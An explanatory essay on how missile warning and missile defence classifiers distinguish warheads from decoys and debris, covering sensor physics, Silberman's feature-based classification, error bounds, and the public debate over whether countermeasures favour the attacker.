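# Decoys, spoofing and the reliability of AI classifiers in missile warning and missile defence

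## What missile warning and missile defence have to recognise

Missile warning means detecting a missile attack and telling the people who have to respond. Missile defence means trying to destroy the missiles, or the warheads they release, before they arrive. Both rely on sensors hundreds or thousands of kilometres from what they measure, and on software that labels the measurements, for example as a launch or a forest fire, or as a warhead or an empty balloon. The adversary builds many of the objects being measured and gains if the labels are wrong, so the question is whether a government can trust them when the adversary is trying to fool the software.

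Most of the public record concerns the United States, but China also pairs infrared satellites with large radars. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes optimism in China that artificial intelligence can tell real alarms from false ones.

### One missile, from launch to impact

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 km. A nuclear-armed ICBM fired from North Korea at Boston would travel about 11,000 km in about 40 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop such an attack. The flight has three phases, and different sensors matter in each.

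A missile's rocket engines burn during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes for current ICBMs, though the same study puts North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 at about 170 seconds. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the bright exhaust plume against the background of the Earth. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the traditional warning satellites orbit about 36,000 km up, where each stays over the same part of the globe. The United States launched the first of them in 1970, under the Defense Support Program, and retired the last two in September 2026, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). Their replacement, the Space-Based Infrared System, remains in service while the Space Force prepares the next generation. The old satellites also detected forest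 fires and volcanic eruptions, so a warning system has to distinguish missiles from other sources of heat.

Identifying a hot spot as a missile takes several processing steps. According to GAO, the new satellites that the Pentagon is putting into low orbit have an on-board processor that searches the raw infrared images for possible targets and joins the detections into two-dimensional tracks. The satellite sends each track to the ground as a standard message containing a position, a motion across the field of view and a brightness. Low orbit brings the sensor much closer to the missile, but each satellite has a given region in view for only about ten minutes, and its speed over the ground makes the target harder to separate from background clutter.

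Satellites and forward-based radars give notice of a launch within about a minute. According to SIPRI's *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), satellites can give the first indication of a nuclear attack, and radar adds the missile's trajectory. The large early-warning radars are phased arrays, whose antennas stay still while electronics steer the beam in millionths of a second, so one radar can track many objects while searching for more. Their software has to sort objects by type and calculate where each came from and where it will land, according to the U.S. Space Force fact sheet *Upgraded Early Warning Radars* (2020).

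Midcourse begins when the last engine stops. The missile releases its warhead, which coasts through space for the next 20 to 30 minutes alongside the spent final stage, bits of insulation, other debris and any decoys. Together these objects make up the threat cloud. There is no longer a plume to detect, so the defence has to find a warhead about a metre long among other objects that may look much like it.

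Lower-frequency radars can follow the cloud of objects but have trouble telling them apart, while higher-frequency radars, in the X band, give a sharper picture, according to *How It Works*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The United States has two large radars meant to tell such objects apart. One is an X-band radar on a floating platform, which has to be in the right place before the attack and whose field of view is too narrow to observe several missiles at once. The other, the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, can follow several, but it works at a longer wavelength and so resolves less detail. It became operational on 4 December 2025, and the U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025) gives its purpose as distinguishing lethal from non-lethal objects and passing the result to the defence's fire control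 system.

That fire control system belongs to Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the US system deployed against ICBMs. By early 2025, GMD had destroyed its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests. It has 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. Each lifts a kill vehicle 1.4 metres long, which carries its own infrared sensor and destroys the warhead by colliding with it. According to the American Physical Society study, the sensor detects the objects in the cloud about one minute before the expected collision, and sees them only as points of light until the last few seconds. In that minute, the on-board computer compares the points with stored information about how the warhead should look, adds any data sent from the ground over a limited link, picks one object and steers into its path.

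Re-entry, the terminal phase, starts at an altitude of about 100 km and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance begins to slow light objects more than heavy ones, which helps the defence tell them apart. But an interceptor can use this difference only if it is launched near the target, so a defence that waits for re-entry can protect a city or a base but not a whole country.

### Why a balloon keeps pace with a warhead

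A decoy that weighs almost nothing can accompany a nuclear warhead for thousands of kilometres in a vacuum, where gravity is the only force that matters. Gravity pulls on an object of mass m with a force GMm/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and r is the distance from its centre. Dividing this force by m gives the acceleration, GM/r², which doesn't depend on the object's mass and is therefore the same for a warhead, a balloon and a loose bolt.

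Two objects that leave the missile at the same point with the same velocity therefore follow the same path, whatever they weigh. In practice their velocities differ slightly, so they drift apart slowly. A difference of one metre per second puts them very roughly a kilometre or two apart after 25 minutes. The defence can learn almost nothing about which object is heavy by tracking their paths, however precisely it does so.

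Air changes this, because deceleration from drag depends on mass. It equals ρv²CA/2m, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C a number that depends on shape, A the area facing the flow and m the mass. A light, broad object therefore slows much more sharply than a dense one. The National Academies, in a 2012 report on missile defence, treated the terminal phase separately because decoys and heavy objects then follow substantially different trajectories. But by the American Physical Society study's estimate, the atmosphere strips lightweight decoys away only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. GMD has to choose its target well before that, above the atmosphere, so it must rely on what the objects look like.

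### Two recognition tasks

Warning and discrimination share hardware, and people sometimes run them together, but they are different problems.

The warning task is to decide whether an attack is under way. The sensors cover most of the globe all the time, and the right answer is almost always no. Most of what they have to reject is ordinary activity, such as fires and rocket launches that threaten nobody. The answer goes to military commanders and national leaders, who may have to consider retaliation. According to the GAO report, US policy is that warning should be "timely, continuous, and unambiguous". Those demands conflict, because waiting is the surest way to remove ambiguity.

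Discrimination is the task of identifying the warhead among the objects in the threat cloud, on the assumption that a missile is already in flight. JASON, the Pentagon's scientific advisory panel, defined it in a classified 2010 report as distinguishing the lethal re-entry vehicles from everything non-lethal that accompanies them. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the report's summary. The panel pointed out that discrimination is necessary even when the attacker uses no decoys, because a spent rocket stage and a fuel tank also have to be ruled out. The result goes to a fire control system and then to a kill vehicle.

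The same radar may serve both missile warning and missile defence. The U.S. Space Force gives its early-warning radars two equally ranked missions, reporting attacks to the warning system and supplying tracks to GMD. The radars operate semi-automatically, and trained staff make a final check that a warning is valid, but nobody can make such a check inside a kill vehicle in its last minute of flight.

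### Classifiers and the errors they make

A classifier is a procedure that assigns a label to an object from measurements of it. Engineers may write its rule by hand, or a computer may fit the rule to a large set of examples. A classifier made the second way is called a learned classifier and is usually a neural network. The measurements describe the object's signature, which is how it looks to a given sensor over time, such as its infrared brightness or its radar echo.

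A decoy is an object that the attacker releases so that the defence will mistake it for a warhead or have more trouble picking out the real one. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or data link false signals so that it reports something that is not there. The difference matters for prevention. A decoy is really in space, and the radar may measure it perfectly, so the mistake is in the interpretation. With spoofing, the measurement itself is false, so even a flawless classifier would give the wrong answer.

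Discrimination can fail in two ways. Leakage occurs when the system treats a warhead as harmless and lets it through, and a false alarm occurs when it reports a warhead that is not there. Neither error rate means much without the other, because a classifier that called every object a warhead would have no leakage but would use up all the interceptors on debris. Missile warning can fail in the same two ways on a larger scale, by missing an attack or by reporting one that nobody has launched.

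### Errors by chance and errors by design

Engineers have good methods for dealing with chance errors. They count the mistakes in a large number of cases and expect roughly the same rate next year. If the rate is too high, they add a second sensor or take a second measurement, which sharply reduces the combined error rate if the two fail independently.

These methods are much less useful when an opponent is causing the errors. According to the American Physical Society study, a civilian research programme usually faces a fixed challenge, whereas missile defence confronts "intelligent and adaptable human adversaries". Such an adversary looks for the cases where the classifier does worst and presents those, rather than drawing at random from the set on which the engineers measured their error rate. A score of 99 per cent on last year's targets therefore does not show how well the classifier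 will do on targets chosen to defeat it.

The defence's expectations about what it will see are vulnerable in the same way. GMD's tests have assumed that the defence knows in advance what the warhead and decoys will look like. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys* (2019) objects that the attacker would control their appearance in a real attack. The Union is a long-standing critic of the programme, but this point seems hard to dispute. It is much less certain how well an attacker would use that control.

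Firing several interceptors also helps less when they all rely on the same choice of target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each interceptor has a 40 per cent chance of mechanical failure, independent of the others. If the defence fires four, the chance that all four fail is less than 3 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that the defence has picked the wrong object for all four. The warhead then gets through with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4⁴, or about 32 per cent, and firing more interceptors at the same object cannot reduce that below 30 per cent.

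States do try to cause such errors. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* dates the first US studies of how to get past missile defences to the early 1950s. North Korea said that a missile it tested in June 2024 carried three warheads and a decoy, although the test probably failed. The JASON panel thought that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise could in principle field countermeasures that the defence could not match at any reasonable extra cost. It also wrote that much remained to be learned about how practical and effective these would be.

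### What outsiders can know

The best evidence on these questions is secret. Governments do not publish the measured signatures of their warheads or the rules their classifiers use, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows in detail which countermeasures North Korea has developed. People with access tend to publish only short, general accounts. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), publishes an annual assessment. Its *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers fiscal year 2025, reports that GMD has demonstrated the ability to defend the United States against a small number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures" when supported by the full set of sensors. The office reserves further detail for a classified report. JASON's 2010 study reached the public only as a summary, six years later.

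The public evidence also includes GAO audits, National Academies studies and published experiments on learned classifiers, which use open data instead of the military's own. Physicists have also worked from first principles. Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000), in *Countermeasures*, used only the open literature to argue that simple countermeasures would defeat the system then planned, and said they did not believe that classified information would significantly alter their conclusions. That seems right for the behaviour of objects in a vacuum, since classification does not change the physics. The claim is harder to support for how finely a particular radar can measure a particular target. The outside critics are also a fairly small group, so their agreement counts for less than it would among people with no ties to each other. Steve Fetter worked on both the 2000 study and the American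 Physical Society's, and a co-chair of the Society's study has a post at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which helped to organise the 2000 study. CSIS calls discrimination "hard but not insurmountable" for a defence with a good mix of sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

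## How a classifier tells a warhead from other objects

In the last minute of its flight, a kill vehicle's computer receives brightness readings from several points of light and has to choose one. Silberman's *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 1998 article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explains how engineers build software to make this kind of choice, using the example of a Navy interceptor facing a shorter-range missile. Outsiders can't say how closely GMD's software follows this method, but the steps are general enough to suit almost any sensor.

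To design a classifier, engineers generate signatures for each class of object, extract features from the signatures, model how the features are distributed, draw decision boundaries between the classes, and compute the probability of error. If the error is too high, they try other features.

### Generating examples

The brightness of an object in space depends on its size, shape, temperature, surface and rotation, and on the sensor's position and noise. The defence will know only some of these during an attack, so engineers generate many signatures for each class, drawing new values for the unknowns each time. Silberman's classes include the warhead, the attitude control module that travels with it and releases it, the spent booster, fragments of solid fuel and separation debris. Labelling the harmless objects is also useful, because their positions and the timing of events such as separation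 give clues to where the warhead is.

The classifier's design depends on what the defence expects to know in flight. If, for example, it will know the time left before the intercept (15, 10 or 5 seconds) and the angle from which it views the object (4° or 8°), engineers can build six specialised classifiers, one for each combination, or a single classifier that covers them all. Each specialised classifier has less variation to allow for, so it will probably make fewer errors under its own conditions. The single one is less accurate but more robust, meaning that its performance suffers less when conditions change. According to Silberman, the choice depends on whether the defence will have those values during the engagement. The attacker also has some control over the warhead's orientation, and therefore over the viewing angle, which is a further reason to prefer the single classifier.

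The signatures can come from flight tests or from simulation. Flight measurements are believable, but there are few of them, and they often come from different instruments than the classifier will use. Silberman points out that the radars the United States used to collect intelligence on missile tests had the best viewing positions, and more sensitivity and resolution than the Navy radar that would have to identify the warhead in combat. Each flight also shows only one version of the threat, although the same missile could fly higher or shed different debris. Simulation can produce as many signatures as engineers want, including for conditions that nobody has observed, but it may leave out some of the physics. Engineers usually check the simulation against a few flights and then use it to produce the signatures they couldn't measure.

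That check has sometimes failed. An Army Science Board (1989) panel reviewing discrimination for the Strategic Defense Initiative found that radar measurements of test objects were reasonably consistent, but that long-wave infrared measurements almost always disagreed with the best available model in overall brightness, spectrum or change over time. The test objects were American, built to imitate Soviet ones, so Soviet secrecy does not explain the disagreement.

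According to the National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), the study committee asked the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body that develops GMD, for the real signature data from all its flight tests, and the agency did not appear to know where they were. The agency had also ended most of its analysis of 40 years of optical data. It may have fixed some of these problems since then.

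### Turning a hundred readings into three numbers

The infrared sensor in Silberman's example measures brightness 20 times a second, which gives 100 readings for each object over five seconds. Each object is so far away that it fills a single pixel, so the only information is the pixel's brightness and how it changes. Bankman, Rogala and Pavek (2001), in *Laser Radar in Ballistic Missile Defense*, estimate that an infrared sensor can resolve a warhead well enough to choose an aiming point only within about 20 km. A fast-closing interceptor has to finish choosing its target more than 200 km away to have time to steer.

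Comparing raw readings one by one would not work well, partly because two recordings of the same object will catch it at different points in its rotation. Silberman reduces the 100 readings to three features:

- mean intensity, the average of the readings
- relative fluctuation, which he calls scintillation: the standard deviation of the readings divided by their mean
- dominant frequency, the frequency between 0.1 and 3 Hz at which the brightness varies most strongly

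He tests these features on the problem of separating the warhead from the attitude control module, using five simulated signatures of each. The two objects have similar temperatures, but the module is larger and so looks brighter, and mean intensity separates them with no overlap. Relative fluctuation helps because the warhead spins steadily while the module tumbles, showing the sensor a varying amount of its surface, but one of the five modules falls among the warheads on this feature. On dominant frequency, one of the warheads falls among the modules. The two groups do separate when he plots fluctuation against frequency, so combining two features can distinguish objects that either feature alone would sometimes misclassify.

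Adding features eventually stops helping. Good features often carry the same information, so the best set of three is seldom the three that do best individually. Noise is another problem, and it affects the warhead more because the warhead is dimmer. When Silberman adds sensor noise, the peak produced by the warhead's slow wobble seems to vanish in two of the five signatures. Five seconds of data can also resolve frequencies only to the nearest 0.2 Hz. Watching for longer would reduce the effect of noise and improve the frequency resolution, but it would leave the interceptor less time to steer.

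### Modelling the features and drawing a boundary

Each signature is now a point in a space with three axes, one per feature. The warheads form one cluster of points and the modules another. The third step is to describe each cluster by a probability distribution, which gives the chance that an object of that class produces a given combination of features.

Silberman uses the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which in two dimensions represents each cluster as an ellipse. It needs only an average and a measure of spread in each direction, so the interceptor's processor can store it in a table and evaluate it in real time. His actual clusters were lopsided, however, and the ellipses did not capture this. A neural network could follow their shape much more closely, because it can draw almost any boundary, but it may also fit chance features of its training examples, which engineers call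 overtraining. One precaution is to train on different subsets of the examples and check that the result stays about the same.

These stored descriptions are a form of reference data, which GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) defines as the features that target objects are expected to display in flight. The report reviews discrimination software that the contractor TRW wrote for an early kill vehicle. That software also extracted features, compared them with the reference data and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the mock warhead. Both programs measure only how well an object matches predictions made before the launch, and they will still produce a ranking if those predictions are wrong.

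To compare an object with the two distributions, Silberman's classifier computes a likelihood ratio,

L(x) = p(x | warhead) / p(x | harmless object),

where x stands for the object's measured features. The top line is the probability of seeing those features if the object is a warhead, and the bottom line is the probability of seeing them if it is not. A large ratio means that the object looks like a warhead. A decision boundary joins all the points that have the same ratio, and with Gaussian clusters it is always a fairly simple curve, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola. Moving the boundary towards the warheads gives fewer false alarms and more leakage, and moving it away does the opposite.

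### Picking one object

Silberman's classifier gives each object a score and selects the highest, even if that object is not a very good match. It has to choose one because each missile in the study carried a single warhead, and an interceptor that destroys its target by collision can hit only one object. A system that judged every object separately against a fixed boundary might label three objects as warheads, or none, and the kill vehicle would not have a single target to steer towards. Silberman's classifier has to observe all the candidates before choosing, because the warhead may be the one it has not yet measured.

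The "most warhead-like" object can mean the one closest to the centre of the warhead cluster, which is a popular rule, or the one with the highest likelihood ratio. Silberman compares the two rules on an artificial set of six warhead points and ten harmless ones whose clusters overlap. When the cloud contains many harmless objects, the closest-to-centre rule picks the wrong object five times out of six, and the likelihood ratio does so half the time. One of the harmless points lies near the centre of the warhead cluster, and with enough harmless objects in the cloud, one will appear there. The likelihood ratio does better because it also accounts for how often harmless objects appear in each place.

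The error levelled off at one half because three of the six warhead points lay beyond every harmless point, so no number of harmless objects drawn from that set could outrank them. This is limited reassurance, since a larger sample would probably have contained some harmless objects that looked more like warheads, as Silberman concedes. He answers that the sample represents everything the defence knows, and that there is no other formal way to predict performance. That argument is reasonable for debris but much weaker for decoys, because the attacker can deliberately supply the extreme case that the sample lacks.

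### How separation determines error

A simple example shows how quickly performance falls as two classes become more alike. Suppose the classifier uses one feature, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both classes. The average is 0 for warheads and d for harmless objects, so d is the separation between the classes in standard deviations. If warheads and harmless objects are equally likely, the best boundary is halfway between the averages, at d/2.

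A warhead falls on the wrong side when its reading is more than d/2 above its average. Write Φ(z) for the fraction of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The probability of that error is then Φ(−d/2), and by symmetry it is the same for a harmless object, so the overall probability of error is

P(error) = Φ(−d/2).

This gives about 2.3 per cent at d = 4, 31 per cent at d = 1, and 50 per cent at d = 0, where the classifier does no better than chance.

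The figures are different when the defence has to pick one object out of several. With one warhead and one harmless object, the defence errs only if the harmless object has the lower reading. The difference between the two readings has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of error is Φ(−d/√2). With more harmless objects, the defence picks correctly only if the warhead has the lowest reading of all.

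| Separation d | One object, fixed boundary | Warhead and one other object | Warhead and ten other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 16% | 8% | 34% |
| 1 | 31% | 24% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 91% |

Silberman's artificial example follows the same pattern. When he set the boundary so that leakage and false alarms were equally likely, each had a probability of 33 per cent, but the chance of picking the wrong one of two objects was only 15 per cent. He proves that, for one warhead and one harmless object, the second probability cannot exceed the first, provided that the scores in each class have a single peak. The last column of the table is less reassuring, because ten extra objects make the defence wrong two times out of three at a separation of 1, although they make little difference at a separation of 4.

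In missile defence, the separation d is called the K factor, and planners have used it as a design goal. The Army Science Board panel reported that the first phase of the Strategic Defense System needed, roughly, to identify more than 75 per cent of the warheads, while the number of other objects mistaken for warheads had to stay below 25 per cent of the number of warheads. The panel thought a full Soviet attack might involve 10,000 warheads and a million other objects. To meet both goals, the defence could mistake only one in 400 of the other objects for a warhead, which requires a K factor of about 3.5 under the bell-curve assumptions.

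Those assumptions seldom hold. Silberman calls equal bell curves rare, and the panel accepted the K factor only as an "entry level concept", warning that the attacker could deliberately change the shape of the distributions. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010) recommended that the Missile Defense Agency bring in independent statisticians to analyse engagements, taking into account uncertainty about the threat's properties. The table also treats the objects as independent of each other, which is not quite true because the module's own motion changes when it spins the warhead. The table illustrates how sensitive the error is to d and should not be used as an estimate for any real warhead.

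When d is zero, the two classes produce the same readings, so no refinement of the software can tell them apart. The only remedy is to measure a different property.

### What radar adds

Radar can measure an object's length, which a single infrared pixel cannot show. To do this, it sends pulses that cover a wide band of frequencies. The smallest distance it can resolve along its line of sight is about c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. A bandwidth of 1,000 MHz gives 15 cm in theory. *Wideband Radar for Ballistic Missile Defense and Range-Doppler Imaging of Satellites* (Camp, Mayhan and O'Donnell, 2000) describes radars that achieve about 25 cm at that bandwidth. At this resolution, a warhead produces separate echoes from its nose, joints and base. The pattern of echoes along the line of sight, called a range profile, shows roughly how long the object is, so a classifier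 can quickly rule out objects much shorter than a warhead.

Early-warning radars cannot tell a warhead from other objects. Their bandwidth is only a few megahertz, so their resolution is tens of metres, and two objects may merge into one echo. The National Research Council judged that they contributed negligibly to picking the target, and wanted the X-band radars to spend all their time on tracking and discrimination.

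Radar also measures motion. When an object rotates, the parts moving towards the radar return a slightly higher frequency than the parts moving away, because of the Doppler effect. Sorting the echoes by distance and frequency gives a two-dimensional image. For one of the radars that Camp and colleagues describe, a rotation of about 3° was enough to make the image as sharp across the line of sight as along it. A series of such images shows how the object spins and wobbles.

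The wobble is useful because it gives a clue to an object's mass, which the object's path through space does not. The missile disturbs everything it releases, and lighter objects tend to turn or wobble more because they have less inertia. The Army Science Board panel therefore expected decoys to show a wider spread of angular motion than warheads, unless the attacker took considerable trouble to prevent it. It said the defence would know the size of this effect reliably only after watching the adversary test its decoys.

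### Combining the evidence

In theory, likelihood ratios make it easy to combine sensors. If the infrared and radar measurements are independent for any given class of object, the software multiplies the two ratios or adds their logarithms. In the bell-curve example, separations of d₁ and d₂ combine into √(d₁² + d₂²). Two sensors with a separation of 2 each have a combined separation of about 2.8, which reduces the error with a fixed boundary from 16 per cent to 8 per cent.

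Combining measurements helps less when they reveal some of the same information. A small object is both dimmer in the infrared and shorter on radar, so a classifier that treats these as independent clues will be too confident. A radar on the ground and a sensor on the kill vehicle also view the threat cloud from different directions and at different resolutions, so the software has to match each radar track to a point of light before it can combine their measurements. If it matches them wrongly, it will assign evidence about the warhead to another object.

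The National Research Council proposed a shared map of the threat cloud, called a target object map. X-band radar and the interceptor's infrared sensor would both observe the cloud on and off for more than 100 seconds as the interceptor approached, and keep exchanging what they found. The committee thought this was the key to discrimination and complained that GMD's design left it out. JASON similarly urged the agency to clear bottlenecks in the flow of information between its sensors, and suggested putting more sensors on drones near the forward radars.

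Another approach is to classify the object separately at each sensor and then combine the results by weighted vote. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* applies this to a network of radars that view the same object from different angles, using simulated echoes from a cone, a cylinder and a cone joined to a cylinder. Sharing only the classifications means much less data has to pass between sensors, but it leaves out most of the detail behind each classification.

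It is harder to say how much using several sensors helps against a determined opponent. An attacker may be able to make a decoy match a warhead's brightness, length or wobble, but matching all three at once is more difficult. The Army Science Board panel thought that engineering experience strongly supported this argument but admitted that nobody could fully quantify it. Bankman and colleagues also write that no sensor of any kind can distinguish a decoy from a warhead if the two are similar enough in shape, material and motion.

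### Letting a neural network find the features

Silberman looked at plots of the signals and thought of three features that might be useful. A neural network makes that step unnecessary. It consists of layers of simple calculations with many adjustable values, or parameters. During training, a computer runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the parameters to reduce the number of wrong labels. Nobody programs the network to calculate average brightness or rate of wobble, but if such a quantity helps separate the classes, training may produce a version of it in one of the layers. Training may also produce features that no engineer would have thought of or could easily explain.

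In *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to classify six simulated objects, three of them cone-shaped targets and three pieces of debris. They turned each radar echo into two pictures, one showing how its Doppler frequencies changed over time and the other how often each frequency recurred. They then retrained a network already trained on a much larger collection of images. Using both pictures instead of one improved accuracy by 0.01 to 0.39 per cent, which suggests that the second picture added very little that the network could not get from the first.

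Jung and colleagues simulated their examples for the reason Silberman gave in 1998. Training takes a lot of data, and they found it impractical to gather measured echoes from real cone-shaped targets and debris with the right movements. They randomly assigned 80 per cent of the simulated images to training, 10 per cent to adjustments and 10 per cent to the final test. Because the test images came from the same simulation as the training images, a high score is weak evidence of how well the network would do on real echoes.

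Classifiers trained on small sets of real data can be inaccurate. *Micro-Doppler-Coded Drone Identification* (2024) describes a network with 12.8 million parameters trained on only 460 labelled radar images. It classified 71.4 per cent of validation images correctly, and the paper attributes this result to the need for much more data. Drones are cheap, and anyone with a radar can collect more data by flying one past it repeatedly, but flights of foreign warheads are rare, and the adversary decides when they happen and what they reveal.

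A network also assigns each object to one of the classes in its training set. In Jung and colleagues' simulation, the cones wobble and the debris tumbles, but no class covers decoys that imitate a warhead's wobble. The network would presumably label a light, cone-shaped decoy with that wobble as one of the cones.

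## How decoys defeat discrimination, and how far the defence can respond

For a classifier like Silberman's to work, the warhead has to look different from everything around it, and roughly as the defence predicted. The other objects can't be too numerous or varied, and the sensors have to measure them correctly. An attacker can try to undermine any of these conditions. Most ideas for doing so are about as old as ballistic missiles, but engineers and physicists still disagree about how well they would work.

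### Which assumption each strategy breaks

The most familiar strategy is to release decoys that imitate the warhead. This breaks the assumption that harmless objects look different, because the decoys' cluster of points now overlaps the warhead cluster. This is difficult because each decoy has to match a particular warhead in every feature the defence measures.

In anti-simulation, the attacker instead disguises the warhead as a decoy, for example by putting it inside a balloon and releasing empty balloons alongside it. Sessler and colleagues consider this easier than making every decoy resemble a specific warhead. The defence can then no longer assume that its reference data describe the warhead. A kill vehicle looking for the brightness and wobble of a bare warhead might even rank the disguised one last.

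An attacker can also defeat discrimination by making every object look different, so that the defence can't assume warheads have a typical appearance. Even if the sensors measured each object perfectly and never confused one with another, the defence still wouldn't know which appearance the attacker had given the warhead. In Undark's *Five Questions for Ted Postol*, Postol, a co-author of the 2000 study, calls it a common misconception that the objects must look alike.

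Releasing many objects breaks the assumption that only a few are plausible targets. Even mediocre decoys help the attacker, as the figures for ten extra objects in the previous section showed. Some of the objects can be debris. According to the American Physical Society study, North Korea has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage. A cruder version is to launch so many missiles at one time and place that they overwhelm the defence, which JASON described as technically the simplest countermeasure.

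Finally, the attacker can interfere with the sensors so that their measurements no longer reliably describe the object. It might jam a radar, or attack one within range of its shorter-range missiles. It might also explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude, creating a large region of ionised gas that weakens and bends radar signals. The American Physical Society study cites Pentagon research from 1963 on ionised regions much weaker than those a nuclear explosion would create. Even these caused position errors averaging 4 km in UHF radars, the type used for early warning, and made the radar echo's apparent size vary by a factor of 10,000. The weakening falls with the square of the frequency, so an X-band radar working at 20 times the frequency would suffer about one four-hundredth as much. Such a radar might keep tracking the objects, but fluctuations in their echoes would still make them harder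 to tell apart.

### The limit on any classifier

There is a mathematical limit to how well any software can separate warheads from decoys. Suppose that an object is equally likely to be either. Write P for the distribution of measured features among warheads and Q for the distribution among decoys. Whatever happens inside it, a classifier amounts to a set A of feature values that it labels "warhead". It makes an error when a warhead falls outside A or a decoy falls inside, so

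P(error) = ½[1 − P(A)] + ½Q(A) = ½[1 − (P(A) − Q(A))].

The best classifier chooses A to make P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible. Statisticians call this largest value the total variation distance, or TV, between the two distributions. The lowest possible error is therefore

(1 − TV)/2.

TV is 1 when the distributions do not overlap, which allows perfect classification, and 0 when they are identical, which makes classification no better than guessing. The best A contains the feature values that are more probable for a warhead than for a decoy, so classifying by the likelihood ratio from the previous section reaches the limit. For two bell curves of equal width, the formula gives the same errors as before, such as 31 per cent at a separation of 1.

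The attacker influences both distributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor reports only whether an object is dim, medium or bright:

| | Dim | Medium | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead, undisguised | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Decoy, original | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Warhead, disguised | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Decoy, adjusted | 30% | 20% | 50% |

In the first two rows, TV is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the lowest possible error is 20 per cent. After the attacker changes both objects, TV falls to 0.1 and the lowest possible error rises to 45 per cent.

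Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the defence knows the new percentages. Suppose instead that the attacker swaps the original appearances, so that warheads are usually bright and decoys usually dim. TV is still 0.6, and a classifier updated for the swap would still be wrong only 20 per cent of the time. One still using the old reference data would be wrong 80 per cent of the time, which is much worse than chance.

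More processing cannot overcome the limit, because any calculation on the features followed by a decision is still a way of choosing A. A better neural network may get closer to the lowest possible error, but it can't recover information that the sensor never received. A new measurement can help because it may reveal a difference that the other sensors missed. It never reduces TV, since the defence could always ignore it.

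Watching for longer also helps, but only against some kinds of variation. Suppose that the average readings for warheads and decoys differ by Δ. Each reading includes fresh sensor noise with standard deviation σ, and objects of the same class also differ from each other with standard deviation τ. If the defence averages n readings of each object, and everything follows a bell curve, the separation is

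d = Δ / √(τ² + σ²/n).

More readings reduce the noise term but not τ, the variation between objects. If Δ and σ are both 1 and τ is 0, taking 16 readings instead of one cuts the error from 31 per cent to 2.3 per cent. If τ is also 1, the same 16 readings cut it only from 36 to 31 per cent, and further readings barely lower it. Making every object different can therefore be effective for the attacker, because it adds variation that more readings do not remove.

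In the simplest case, the defence has to pick one object out of several that it cannot tell apart. If there are N decoys and one warhead, a single guess is right with probability 1/(N + 1). With 20 decoys, that is less than 5 per cent. If the sensors can rule out nine decoys in every ten, only two remain and the probability rises to one in three. If the attacker releases 100 decoys, the same sensors leave ten and the probability falls to one in 11. The defence would have to rule out 98 of the 100 to get back to one in three.

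Neither side disputes this arithmetic. They disagree about how small a real attacker can make TV and how many good decoys it can deploy.

### Why many experts favour the attacker

Sessler and colleagues made the most detailed public case. There was almost no direct evidence about the countermeasures of emerging missile states, so they relied on what they called "THINKINT", or intelligence by thinking. They looked for the simplest countermeasures that might work, instead of the most advanced ones a state might build. They concluded that a warhead in a balloon could look the same as the empty balloons to every sensor in the planned system, including its radars, satellites and kill vehicle.

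They also argued that the attacker has the advantage. The defence has to settle on its design first, and much of that design is public, so the attacker can tailor its countermeasures to it. The defence also has to work the first time it is used, and a single failure could lead to the loss of a city.

The system they judged inadequate was better equipped for discrimination than the one the United States went on to build. They assumed it would have all its planned sensors. According to Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), the plan included eight or nine very large X-band radars, whereas GMD had a single, somewhat smaller one.

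US intelligence agencies, which had no stake in the critics' case, gave the argument some support. In a 1999 estimate that the 2000 study quotes, they wrote that countries developing ballistic missiles "would also develop various responses" to US defences, and "could develop countermeasures" by the time they flight-tested their missiles. The American Physical Society study reports this more strongly than the wording supports. It has the agencies saying that such states would likely have developed countermeasures by then, but "could" refers only to ability. North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017. The one decoy test that the Society describes, the probable failure of June 2024, came almost seven years later. North Korea may have been slow, or it may have done the earlier work out of sight.

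JASON's view carries more weight than most because the Missile Defense Agency paid for the study and gave the panel full access to its information. The panel thought the attacker could in principle win the competition on cost, and it described how the agency had come to take the problem more seriously. The agency had sponsored a Red Team of outside scientists, organised by the Institute for Defense Analyses, to challenge its theory of discrimination. The team began with no inside knowledge, but later received it and continued its work as the Black Team.

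The agency changed its approach radically in 2006 on the Black Team's advice. It replaced some long-held assumptions with what JASON considered a more realistic view of the threat and of what effective countermeasures could do. It started new programmes at once, but expensive hardware was already in place and existing contracts were hard to change. By 2010, JASON feared that the agency would carry out its new plans more slowly than the threat was growing.

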